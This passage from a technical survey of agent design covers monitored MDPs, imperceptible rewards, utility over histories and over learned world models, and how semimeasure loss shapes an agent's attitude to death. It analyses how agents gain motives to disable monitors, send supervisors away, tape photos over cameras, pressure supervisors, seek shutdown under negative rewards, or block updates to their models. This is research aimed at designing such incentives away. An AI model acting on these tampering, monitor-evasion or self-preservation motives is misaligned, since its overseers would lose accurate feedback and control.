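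In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses whether to observe the reward and incurs a fixed penalty if it does. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) study a more general setting in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. The environment always generates a reward $r^E_t$, but a separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent sees. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch monitoring on by walking to a button. It then sees its rewards but is penalized for as long as monitoring stays on.

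With $s^M_t$ and $a^M_t$ for the monitor's state and the agent's action on it, the agent observes

$$\hat r_t \sim f(r^E_t, s^M_t, a^M_t)$$

The result is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the agent received no reward information. The agent's goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right]$$

where $r^M_t$ is the monitor's own reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The environment's reward counts in full whether or not the agent sees it.

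*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In a task with sparse rewards, by contrast, the agent sees a reward of 0 at most steps, and each of those zeros is accurate.

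Suppose cleaning the hall earns 0.4 per step and the supervisor always watches. Cleaning the cellar earns 0.8, but the supervisor watches only a quarter of the time. A robot that records every unobserved reward ($\bot$) as 0 estimates the cellar at 0.2 and wrongly prefers the hall. If it averages only the rewards it sees, it correctly estimates 0.8. But this works only if the supervisor's presence doesn't depend on the quality of the work. A supervisor who comments only on bad work gives the robot a biased sample.

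Treating an unobserved reward ($\bot$) as zero is more dangerous when rewards can be negative. Suppose the robot loses a point each time it scratches a table. If it records a 0 whenever nobody is watching, it can raise its recorded total by sending the supervisor away before it moves the furniture. The robot then has a motive to disable its monitor, even though its actual task gives it none.

Some rewards may stay invisible whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues warn in *Beyond Optimism* that optimism can then stop an agent from exploring further, because nothing corrects its assumption that an unknown action is excellent if it never sees the reward. They instead have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. They prove that their algorithm converges to a policy with the best worst-case result and give the first bound on how much experience this takes. The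 drawback is that such a robot will avoid a cellar that nobody ever inspects, even if cleaning it would be very valuable.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, let the agent predict rewards it can't see from similar situations where it could. With such a reward model, agents found nearly optimal policies in environments that count as unsolvable under the theory. But the agents sometimes extrapolated too far. For instance, a robot rewarded for mopping tiles might soak a wooden floor when no one is supervising it. To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling make the agent more cautious where its reward predictions are uncertain.

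An agent that handles $\bot$ correctly gains nothing by hiding bad scores or displaying good ones. But the monitor's reward is an ordinary reward, so if the agent loses points whenever monitoring is on, it has a motive to switch monitoring off once it has learned enough, or to disable whatever deducts the points. The function $f$ could also return a false number, which would bring back the corruption problem.

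### Rewards that never reach the agent

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) considers agents that never perceive their reward. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity usually does not see the life that the donation saves in Africa, even though saving that life is the purpose of the donation.

Model-based utility attaches a reward to each hidden state of a model of the world. Kosoy gives an example in which an agent could never learn to pursue such a reward. One of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The agent does not know which action is better, and it cannot learn this from experience because both states always produce the same observation. Whatever it does, it expects a reward of ½ per step, while an agent that knew the right action could obtain 1 at every step after the first.

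Kosoy therefore defines rewards on "instrumental states", each of which consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible series of actions. Two hidden states with the same probabilities correspond to the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The reward can depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal, at least statistically, but the agent does not have to run it. Two situations with identical histories may have different rewards if a test would give different results in each.

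A second condition concerns mixtures. For any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$, and any probability $p$,

$$R\big(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\big) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

Suppose a robot cleans a dark cellar and can turn on a light to take one picture. A clean floor looks clean with probability 0.9, a dirty floor with probability 0.2 and a half-clean floor with probability 0.55. If no other observation distinguishes these floors, the half-clean floor gives the same predictions as a fair coin flip between a clean floor and a dirty one. Its reward must therefore be midway between theirs, even if the designer considers a half-clean floor worthless. Otherwise the reward would again depend on something that no observation could reveal.

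Kosoy proves that a continuous reward function satisfies this condition exactly when an experiment can estimate it. The experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop and a score for the resulting history, and the expected score equals the reward of the starting state. In the cellar, scoring a clean picture as 1 and a dirty one as 0 gives rewards of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2.

An agent may destroy what it values by observing it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also sends the machinery into chaotic motion that ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, and usually can't see the paperclips it values.

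Kosoy also proves a regret bound for agents that see which state they are in but must discover what it means. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can tell gold balls from silver ones but has to test which are heavier. The average regret per step shrinks roughly as the cube root of $1-\gamma$. With $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective number of steps, total regret grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$, the same rate as for paid queries.

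The bound assumes that the agent cannot make irreversible mistakes, and the framework handles the agent's own destruction poorly. If a destroyed agent receives the same observation forever, all outcomes after its destruction form one instrumental state with one fixed reward. A robot bodyguard could then value dying to save someone no more than dying for nothing. Kosoy notes that defining rewards on unobservable states would solve this but remove the guarantee that the agent can learn.

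This agent receives no reward signal that it could seize. Faking a picture during the experiment gains it nothing, because the reward belongs to the state in which the experiment began. But the robot may have a motive to tamper beforehand. If it tapes a photo of a clean floor over its camera, any later picture is certain to look clean, so its state is worth 1, more than the 0.9 for a floor that really is clean. The designer could base the score on a test that exposes the photo, such as asking a visitor about the floor, but the robot would then have a motive to influence the visitor.

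## Utility defined over interaction histories

Kosoy's agent receives no reward signal but still needs a model of the states its rewards depend on. A simpler agent has only a function $u$ that assigns a number to its interaction history, so its percepts can consist of observations alone. The agent remembers its past actions and observations, applies $u$ to the histories that might result from each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

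### Four versions of the formula

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called this design an observation-utility maximiser. It keeps AIXI's belief and its way of looking ahead. If the agent's life ends at step $m$, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} u(h_{1:m})\; \xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

The only change from AIXI's formula is that $u(h_{1:m})$ replaces the total reward $r_k + \dots + r_m$.

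Ring and Orseau's general agent assigns a utility to the history at every step and sums these utilities, weighted by its horizon function. Dewey's version is the special case in which only step $m$ has any weight. The general form can also be converted to Dewey's by treating the weighted sum over all steps as the utility of the complete history, provided that the relative weights of any two steps don't depend on when the agent chooses.

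Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed an agent without a fixed last step. At step $k$ it applies $u$ to whole histories up to some later step $m_k$, and this planning horizon moves forward as the agent does. Alex Mennen wrote *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* as a response to her post. He moved the utility inside AIXI's sum over programs:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m}\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

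The program $q$ simulates a whole world, so $u(q, a_{1:m})$ can depend on anything that happens in that world when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:m}$, including events the agent never sees.

| Agent | What receives a number | When |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The latest percept, through its reward | At every step |
| Ring and Orseau | The history so far | At every step |
| Dewey | The complete history | Once, at the last step |
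| Heinisch | The history up to the planning horizon | Once, at a horizon that keeps moving |
| Mennen | The program behind the world, with the agent's actions | Once, at the last step |

Heinisch replied that her framework already covers Mennen's. One can average his utilities over all programs that fit the history, weighting each by its probability:

$$u(h_{1:m}) = \frac{\sum_q u(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

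Suppose a robot's floor sensor reads "clean". The robot assigns probability 0.8 to a world in which the sensor works and 0.2 to a world in which it has jammed over a dirty floor. If a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, this history has a utility of 0.8. A function based only on the reading would return 1.

Mennen thought his version removed the danger of wireheading. Heinisch answered that it does only if somebody can specify which worlds contain delusion boxes. The designer would need a function that can read the code of an arbitrary program and find the part that represents the dirt on the floor.

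### No incoming reward to seize

Heinisch compares AIXI to someone watching bars on a screen, who wants the bars as high as possible but cannot connect them to any pattern in the world. With a utility $u$ defined over histories, the motives to threaten, deceive or replace a supervisor disappear unless $u$ refers to the supervisor. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility is the share of its camera images that show a clean floor. A higher score from the supervisor doesn't change any of the images, so the robot has no reason to pressure the supervisor or alter the stored score. If $u$ instead counted messages of approval, the robot would have a reason to pressure the person who writes them.

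Overwriting the memory cell that holds the calculated utility does not help the robot either. The robot compares possible histories by applying $u$ to them, and a false number in the cell does not change the utility of any history.

Hibbard objected that a reward maximiser could behave like an observation-utility maximiser if the environment gave it $u(h_{1:m})$ as a reward. This holds as long as the reward equals exactly $u(h_{1:m})$. But if some action increases the reward beyond this amount, the reward maximiser takes that action, while the observation-utility maximiser gains nothing from the increase.

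The drawback is that the designer must write down $u$ before the agent starts. Heinisch calls this a strictly harder problem than providing rewards, because a supervisor can decide on rewards along the way. She also calls it strictly safer, which is too strong. If the percepts include rewards, the designer can choose their total, $u(h_{1:m}) = r_1 + \dots + r_m$, and the agent is then AIXI. A supervisor who notices a mistake can also change later rewards but not a fixed $u$.

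### What actions add

An agent whose utility depends on its observations can still gain by altering its sensors, as the courier robot with the delusion box did. For example, if a cleaning robot gets clean images 90% of the time by cleaning, it can raise that to 100% by taping a photo of a clean room over its lens.

Letting $u$ depend on actions helps somewhat, because the history also records what the robot did to get its images. A robot that sweeps the floor and a robot that tapes up a photo may see the same images, but they send different commands to their motors, so the designer can set $u$ to 0 for every history that contains the taping.

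In Ring and Orseau's setting, the program for the delusion box is part of the action, so $u$ can depend on it. If the program swaps "clean" and "dirty", $u$ can be defined to reverse the swap. If it prints "clean" every time, the history no longer contains the true reading, but $u$ can still be 0 whenever the box runs any program other than the original. The goal-seeking agent lacks this protection because its utility depends on observations alone.

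To write such a rule, however, the designer must already know about the box and which part of the action controls it. Mennen argues that a ban on wireheading would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. Suppose the designer bans the tape but forgets that the robot can turn its camera towards a spotless wall, which gives clean images 97% of the time. The robot turns its camera, because cleaning gives clean images only 90% of the time.

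The same motor command can also have different effects in different places. A movement that covers the lens in one room may wipe it in another. A sensible ban would therefore have to depend on the robot's surroundings, but the only information $u$ receives about them comes from the robot's observations, which the robot can influence.

In principle, a utility that depends on actions can produce any behaviour. Given any program that chooses actions from a history, let $u$ be 1 if every action so far matches the program's choice and 0 otherwise. The agent then copies the program, so it never wireheads if the program never does. But the designer has to write the whole behaviour by hand, and the agent's ability to plan contributes nothing.

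### Utility functions without a best policy

Wyeth and Hutter develop the theory of such agents rigorously in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They think AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, and they want designers to be able to specify the utility function instead. Their version of AIXI maximises expected utility under the universal mixture for a wide class of utility functions $u$. They restrict the class because some utility functions have no best policy.

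Mennen and others give nearly the same example. An agent that lives forever can press a button. If it first presses the button at step $t$, its utility is $1 - 1/t$, and if it never presses it, its utility is 0. Pressing at step 10 gives a utility of 0.9, and pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that always waits has a utility of 0.

A moving horizon doesn't solve this problem. If the agent always looks 100 steps ahead, it plans at every step to press the button 100 steps later, so it never presses it. Mennen suggests choosing a policy within a small margin of the highest attainable value and keeping to it forever. With a margin of 0.001, the agent can press at any step after the thousandth.

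An agent that doubts its own future behaviour may also stop waiting. Mennen changes the example so that waiting forever is worth 1, but a third action is worth −1,000 if the agent takes it before pressing the button. An agent that fully trusts itself waits forever. If it instead expects a one-in-a-million chance of taking the third action by accident at each later step, it presses the button at step 32. Waiting one more step would gain about 0.00095 but add about 0.001 in expected loss.

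Wyeth and Hutter rule out the original example by requiring $u$ to be continuous. For every infinite history,

$$u(h_{1:\infty}) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \inf_{h'} u(h_{1:n}h') = \lim_{n \to \infty} \sup_{h'} u(h_{1:n}h')$$

where $h'$ ranges over all possible continuations after step $n$. The infimum is the lowest utility that a continuation could bring (or the limit of ever lower ones), and the supremum is the corresponding upper limit. The two must approach each other as $n$ grows, so that after enough steps nothing that happens later can change the utility by more than a tiny amount.

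Discounted rewards satisfy this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the rewards after step 10 change the total by less than 0.001. The button example violates the condition, because an agent that has not yet pressed the button could still end up with 0 or almost 1, however many steps have passed. A goal such as "the room is clean infinitely often" also violates it, because no finite part of the history settles whether the goal is met.

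Under this condition, a best policy exists. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest attainable value. With finitely many actions and percepts, it has a subsequence whose policies agree on more and more of their initial steps and so converge to a limit policy. Very late choices hardly affect a continuous utility, so the limit policy attains the highest value. This fails in the button example because the utility is not continuous. The policies "press at step $t$" converge to never pressing, and the value drops from almost 1 to 0 in the limit.

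A continuous utility is also bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts. Boundedness matters because *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, an unbounded utility leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. The proof also relies on other assumptions, which de Blanc considers plausible, with one possible exception.

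The difficulty arises because short programs can describe enormous numbers. A hypothesis that needs 20 extra bits has a millionth of the weight, but its utility may be far more than a million times as large. As programs get longer, the utilities can grow faster than the weights shrink, and then the sum of weighted utilities doesn't converge. Heinisch's agent avoids this if it looks a finite number of steps ahead, because it then considers only finitely many histories. She also explored infinite utilities, after meeting someone who assigned infinite negative utility to every moment at which he was not alive.

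### The missing probability

A universal agent has another problem that does not arise with ordinary probabilities. Suppose that half the weight of its belief is on programs that print the percept 1 next, a quarter on programs that print 0, and a quarter on programs that run forever without printing anything more. The belief then gives 1 a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.25. The missing quarter is the semimeasure loss:

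$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

No general procedure can identify all the programs that have stalled, so the universal mixture includes them. A computer can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

Solomonoff's normalisation divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which here gives 2/3 and 1/3. Leike notes that the normalised belief is still limit-computable. But Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that a computer can approximate from below. Instead, they compare two ways of interpreting the missing probability.

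### Death or ignorance

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. They prove that a reward maximiser behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Designers don't have to program in this zero, because the agent's total reward stops growing when the rewards stop.

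For general utilities, Wyeth and Hutter show that every semimeasure of this kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The probability of a finite history is the probability that the interaction produces that history and then stops. The designer must therefore assign utilities to finite histories too. Continuity now also requires that dying very late have nearly the same utility as living on.

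Under the other interpretation, the loss reflects the agent's ignorance. Some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, but the world may well continue. In the example above, the agent knows only that percept 1 has a probability of at least 0.5 and percept 0 at least 0.25. Its belief is compatible with any division of the remaining 0.25 between the two.

The Choquet integral evaluates a policy by the worst compatible distribution. If percept 1 is worth 1 and percept 0 is worth nothing, the result is 0.5, and if one swaps the two utilities, it is 0.25. For non-negative utilities, the definition is

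$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the belief gives to a utility of at least $b$.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much the choice can matter. At each step, the agent takes action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to that number. Action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive steps have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

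The cautious policy always takes action 1 and is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The risky policy always takes action 2. If its missing probability means death, the first reward contributes 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ and each later reward contributes a quarter as much as the one before:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The cautious policy is therefore better. If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent has to consider what might follow once the predictions stop. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every remaining step.

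| Rewards received before the predictions stop | Probability | Utility if the agent dies | Utility with the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

After $t$ rewards, the last column is $2 - 2^{-t}$. The Choquet value of the risky policy is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(t+1)}\left(2 - 2^{-t}\right) = 2 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

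The integral gives the same answer directly. The utility is certain to be at least 1, which contributes 1. It reaches 1.5 with probability ½ and 1.75 with probability ¼, so the next two contributions are ½ × ½ = ¼ and ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, and the series 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … sums to 4/3. The cautious policy has no missing probability and is still worth 1, so the ranking is reversed.

Assuming the worst makes the agent bolder because even the worst continuation in this environment yields 1 per step, while death yields nothing. The Choquet integral also allows continuations that contradict the environment's rule, such as one in which action 2 yields only 1.

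If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would add nothing, and the risky policy would be worth 2/3 under both interpretations. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would therefore change the best policy, even if the environment never gave that reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are always equal for sums of non-negative rewards when 0 is among the possible rewards.

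Neither interpretation is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The death interpretation allows more utility functions, because the Choquet integral always assigns a finite history the value of its worst continuation and so cannot represent a preference for even the worst life over death.

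### Agents with negative rewards

Because death is implicitly worth 0, whether a reward maximiser avoids or seeks it depends on the range of its rewards. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

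Suppose a cleaning robot has ten steps left and expects a reward of 0.3 per step. Staying alive is worth 3, and death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −7 and death is still worth 0, so the robot looks for a way to end the interaction.

Shifting the rewards changes the goal here, as in any interaction that may stop early, because the shift doesn't apply to the steps after death. If the designer modelled death as an explicit state with a reward of −1 per step, death would be worth −10, and the robot would again prefer living to dying, by a margin of 3.

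An agent given negative rewards might not resist shutdown, but it would stop working as soon as it found a way to die, and it might do damage in the process. A utility function over finite histories gives the designer more control because the utility of stopping does not have to depend on the range of rewards. For example, it could give a robot high utility for cleaning the room and then stopping, but low utility for stopping at once.

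An agent learning about its environment can only observe that it has survived, so its evidence about death is one-sided. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability ½ at each step. After surviving ten steps, it favours the safe world by 1,024 to 1, even if it is in the dangerous world and has been lucky.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of dying on the course it actually follows falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true probability is. AIXI may still expect an action it has never tried to be deadly. For example, a robot that has always stayed upstairs might become certain of surviving there but remain convinced that driving down the stairs would destroy it.

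### What a computer can approximate

The missing probability also affects how one should define value. AIXI's one-line formula multiplies the total reward by the probability that percepts continue to step $m$. If the agent dies earlier, the rewards it has already received add nothing to the value. In the perilous environment, the chance of surviving $m$ steps of the risky policy is $2^{-m}$, so as $m$ grows, the policy's value under this formula approaches 0 instead of 2/3.

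The recursive definition of value counts each reward when it arrives. Leike shows that it correctly maximises expected reward and is easier to compute. Leike and Hutter rely on it in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) for their limit-computable, infinite-horizon version of AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result about the value itself when it is defined by the Choquet integral. If a computer can approximate both the belief and a continuous utility function from below, it can also approximate the optimal value from below, with estimates that never fall. The computer can start by assuming the worst continuation of every history, so finding that a program prints another percept can never lower the estimate. With negative rewards and the death interpretation, the same discovery may lower the estimate, and the guarantee fails in general.

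This can help show that Hutter's reduced agent, with its limits on program length and running time, converges to AIXI as those limits grow. It does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's agent, because their proof needs only limit computability.

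## Utility defined over a learned world model

Mennen's agent can care about unseen parts of the world, but only if its designer supplies a function that can find the dirt on the floor in the code of any possible program. In Hibbard's more modest version, the agent first learns a single model of its environment, and its utility function then refers to things in that model.

He arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight while he was writing, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cares about how the dogs are doing, and he judged this from his mental model of the house, not from what he could see. Watching a film would change what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

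### From history to model to utility

In the first step, the agent looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$. The program may use random numbers, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it produces the percepts in $h$ when it is given the actions. Shorter programs again start with more weight:

$$\hat q = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, whereas AIXI would keep all the programs and average over them. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a practical agent would have to settle for a good one.

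The second step uses the hidden states of the winning program. Let $z$ be one possible history of these states. The agent works out how probable each $z$ is, given what it has done and observed, and averages the utilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \hat q)\; u(h, z)$$

Suppose a cleaning robot's model has one hidden variable, the true state of the floor. The floor starts dirty, and a sweep cleans it with probability 0.9. The camera shows a clean image with probability 0.95 if the floor is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. After a sweep and a clean image, the floor is clean with probability 0.855/(0.855 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, this probability is also the utility of the history.

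Suppose the robot tapes a photo of a clean floor over its lens and never sweeps. The camera shows a clean floor, but the model accounts for the tape because the robot's action is part of the history. The floor is still dirty, so the utility is 0. Hibbard stresses that this works only because $u$ depends on actions as well as observations.

An agent that keeps only its most probable model can choose a worse action. The earlier robot thought a working sensor four times as likely as a jamming one. Sweeping at every step gave 2.889 clean steps with a working sensor and none with a jamming one. Suppose calling a cleaner gives 2.5 clean steps in either case. Weighted by probability, sweeping is worth only 2.31, so the robot should call the cleaner. If it keeps only the more probable model, it values sweeping at 2.889 and sweeps instead.

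### An agent that keeps watching

Hibbard's main example has three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is true or false. They change as follows, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

At each step, there is also a 0.01 chance that noise flips the new value of $s$. Without noise, the variables run through a cycle of seven steps (or stay false forever, if all three start out false):

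| Step | $s$ | $r$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | true | false |
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true |

The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. Three of its action variables work as a simple delusion box. One turns the box on, and the other two set what the agent will observe in place of $s$ and $v$. A fourth action variable, $a$, is the agent's guess at $r$. The utility is 1 when $a_t$ equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

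During an initial training period, a separate utility function makes the agent learn its environment. The agent can infer that the hidden variable $r$ exists because the two visible variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven steps. Also, when the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued in the background, so something outside the observations must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard searched 1,458 simple combinations of rules and starting values by computer, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern.

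After training, the agent has to decide whether to use the box. While it watches, it can always guess correctly, because $r_t$ is a copy of $s_{t-1}$, which it saw one step earlier. If it then blinds itself, it still knows $r$ on the first blind step, because it saw the previous $s$. On the second and third steps, $r$ is a copy of an $s$ that it did not see. It can calculate that $s$ from older observations, but noise may have flipped the value, so each guess is right with probability 0.99.

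On the fourth blind step, the guess depends on two values that noise may have flipped. If both were flipped, the errors cancel, so the guess is right with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. In general, if the guess depends on $k$ possible flips, it is right whenever an even number of them happened:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.98^k\right)$$

| Blind step | Possible flips $k$ | Probability of a correct guess |
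|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.971 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 28 | 0.784 |
| 100 | 57 | 0.658 |

The probability falls towards 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The agent gains nothing from the box to offset this loss, so it keeps watching. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the accuracy as 0.99 for an agent that watches and 0.5 for a blind one. By its equations, the watching agent's accuracy is slightly above 0.99, and the blind agent's takes a long time to fall to 0.5.

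An agent with a different utility function would behave very differently in the same world. If its utility were 1 whenever it observed "true" in the place of $s$, its utility would average about 0.5 per step if it only watched and 1 if it set the observation to "true" itself.

The motive to watch is fairly weak, however. The agent loses 0.01 of expected utility once if it looks away for a single step, and it regains full knowledge as soon as it looks again. If each look used energy worth more than 0.01 of utility, the agent would sometimes skip one.

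### When observation is worthless

In Hibbard's second example, the agent can observe the variable it has to guess but must guess its value a step ahead. The variable takes a new random value every four steps and stays the same in between. Hibbard calculates that an agent that watches guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, which gives an average of 0.875. A blind agent gets 0.5. (If the agent chooses each action before it receives that step's percept, as in the standard setting, a second step becomes a coin toss and the average is 0.75.)

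Hibbard concludes that this agent will not delude itself either. But the agent only needs to look once after each random change. It already knows the value for the other three steps, so it loses nothing by using the box during them.

Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. If the noise in his first example were zero, the agent could predict $r$ correctly forever, with or without the box. It would not seek out delusion, but it would have no reason to avoid it. He later replied that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

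This reply is not quite enough. Even in a noisy world, the part the agent cares about can be predictable, as it is most of the time in the second example. Uncertainty also matters only if the agent can do something about it. Hibbard's agents score points for guessing, so better information directly improves their scores, but a cleaning robot scores points for a clean floor, so observing the floor does not by itself improve its score.

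In the robot example above, one sweep gives an expected utility of 0.9 whether or not the robot looks afterwards. A clean image raises the estimate to 0.99 and a dirty one lowers it to 0.33, and these average to 0.9 when weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot can now sweep a second time, with a penalty of 0.3. Without sight, it does best to stop after one sweep, with an expected utility of 0.9. If it can see, it sweeps again only after a dirty image, and its expected utility rises to 0.94. Looking adds 0.04 here, but it would add nothing if a second sweep were impossible.

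The design therefore removes the agent's motive to fake a clean image, because faking changes only the image. The agent's motive to keep observing depends instead on whether it can use what it sees.

### Which model judges the future

An agent that plans ahead has to assign utilities to histories that have not happened yet. By the end of such a history, it will have observed more and may hold a different model. Hibbard's original formula can be read as finding the best model separately for each possible future history, which would give the agent a new way to cheat.

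Suppose the robot has swept the room but doesn't know where the dust went. In one model, with weight 0.6, the brush pushed the dust under the rug. In the other, with weight 0.4, the dust went into the robot's bag. The utility is 1 if the dust is in the bag and 0 if it is under the rug. The robot can weigh the bag on an unreliable scale, which reads "heavy" with probability 0.9 if the dust is inside and 0.5 if it isn't.

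After a "heavy" reading, the weights become 0.36 and 0.30 before rescaling, so the bag model takes the lead. After a "light" reading, the rug model stays ahead. Weighing the bag does not move any dust, but it may still look attractive:

| How the robot judges the future | Expected utility without weighing | Expected utility with weighing |
|---|---|---|
| By the single model that will then be most probable | 0 | 0.5 |
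| By all models, with the weights they will then have | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| By the single model that is most probable now | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot weighs the bag because the result might change which model it considers most probable. If the reading is "light", it can weigh the bag again and stop once the model that gives it higher utility is the most probable. The agent in the second row has no such incentive. Under Bayes' rule, an agent cannot expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, so no experiment looks good merely because of the conclusion it might lead to. That guarantee fails when the agent uses only the most probable model, because a small change in the weights can then move the utility from 0 to 1.

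*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses the third rule. The agent finds the best model $q_m$ for its present history $h_m$ and applies that model to every future history it considers. It therefore gains nothing by later adopting a model that makes outcomes look better.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, poses a similar choice by offering the most pleasant delusions imaginable but making its user useless to the real world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* notes that a reward maximiser would enter the machine and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. The second agent's refusal again depends on which model it uses. Someone outside knows that the friends in the machine are not real, but someone inside may believe that they are, so an agent that judged the machine by the beliefs it would hold inside would enter.

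Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses the same reasoning to explain why he does not become a drug addict. He predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

The present model may be wrong, so an agent that judges by it can make mistakes. Hibbard's example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, a robot whose model leaves out the space under the rug would value a room with dust hidden there as highly as a clean one. If it learned about the space, it would spend time lifting the rug, which is wasted effort according to its present model. Hibbard warns that an agent may therefore try to block future updates to its model and utility function.

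His first remedy is to divide the work between two agents. One learns a model by observing people and never acts, and the other then receives the model and starts to act. This gives the second agent a better start, but its model will still contain mistakes. Whether such an agent would also want to rewrite its utility function is a related question that arises for history utilities too.

### State utilities that reward delusion

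In an appendix to their paper, Everitt and Hutter put Hibbard's argument into a simpler form. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The inner state $\check s$ contains things such as the floor or a chessboard, and the delusion $d$ describes what the agent has done to its own sensors. A utility function is "inner-state-based" if it depends only on $\check s$. The value of an action $a$ is then

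$$V(a) = \sum_{\check s,\, d} P(\check s, d \mid a)\, u(\check s) = \sum_{\check s} P(\check s \mid a)\, u(\check s)$$

Because $u(\check s)$ is the same for every delusion $d$, the probabilities of the delusions add up and $d$ drops out of the sum. An agent of this kind has no incentive to tamper with its sensors.

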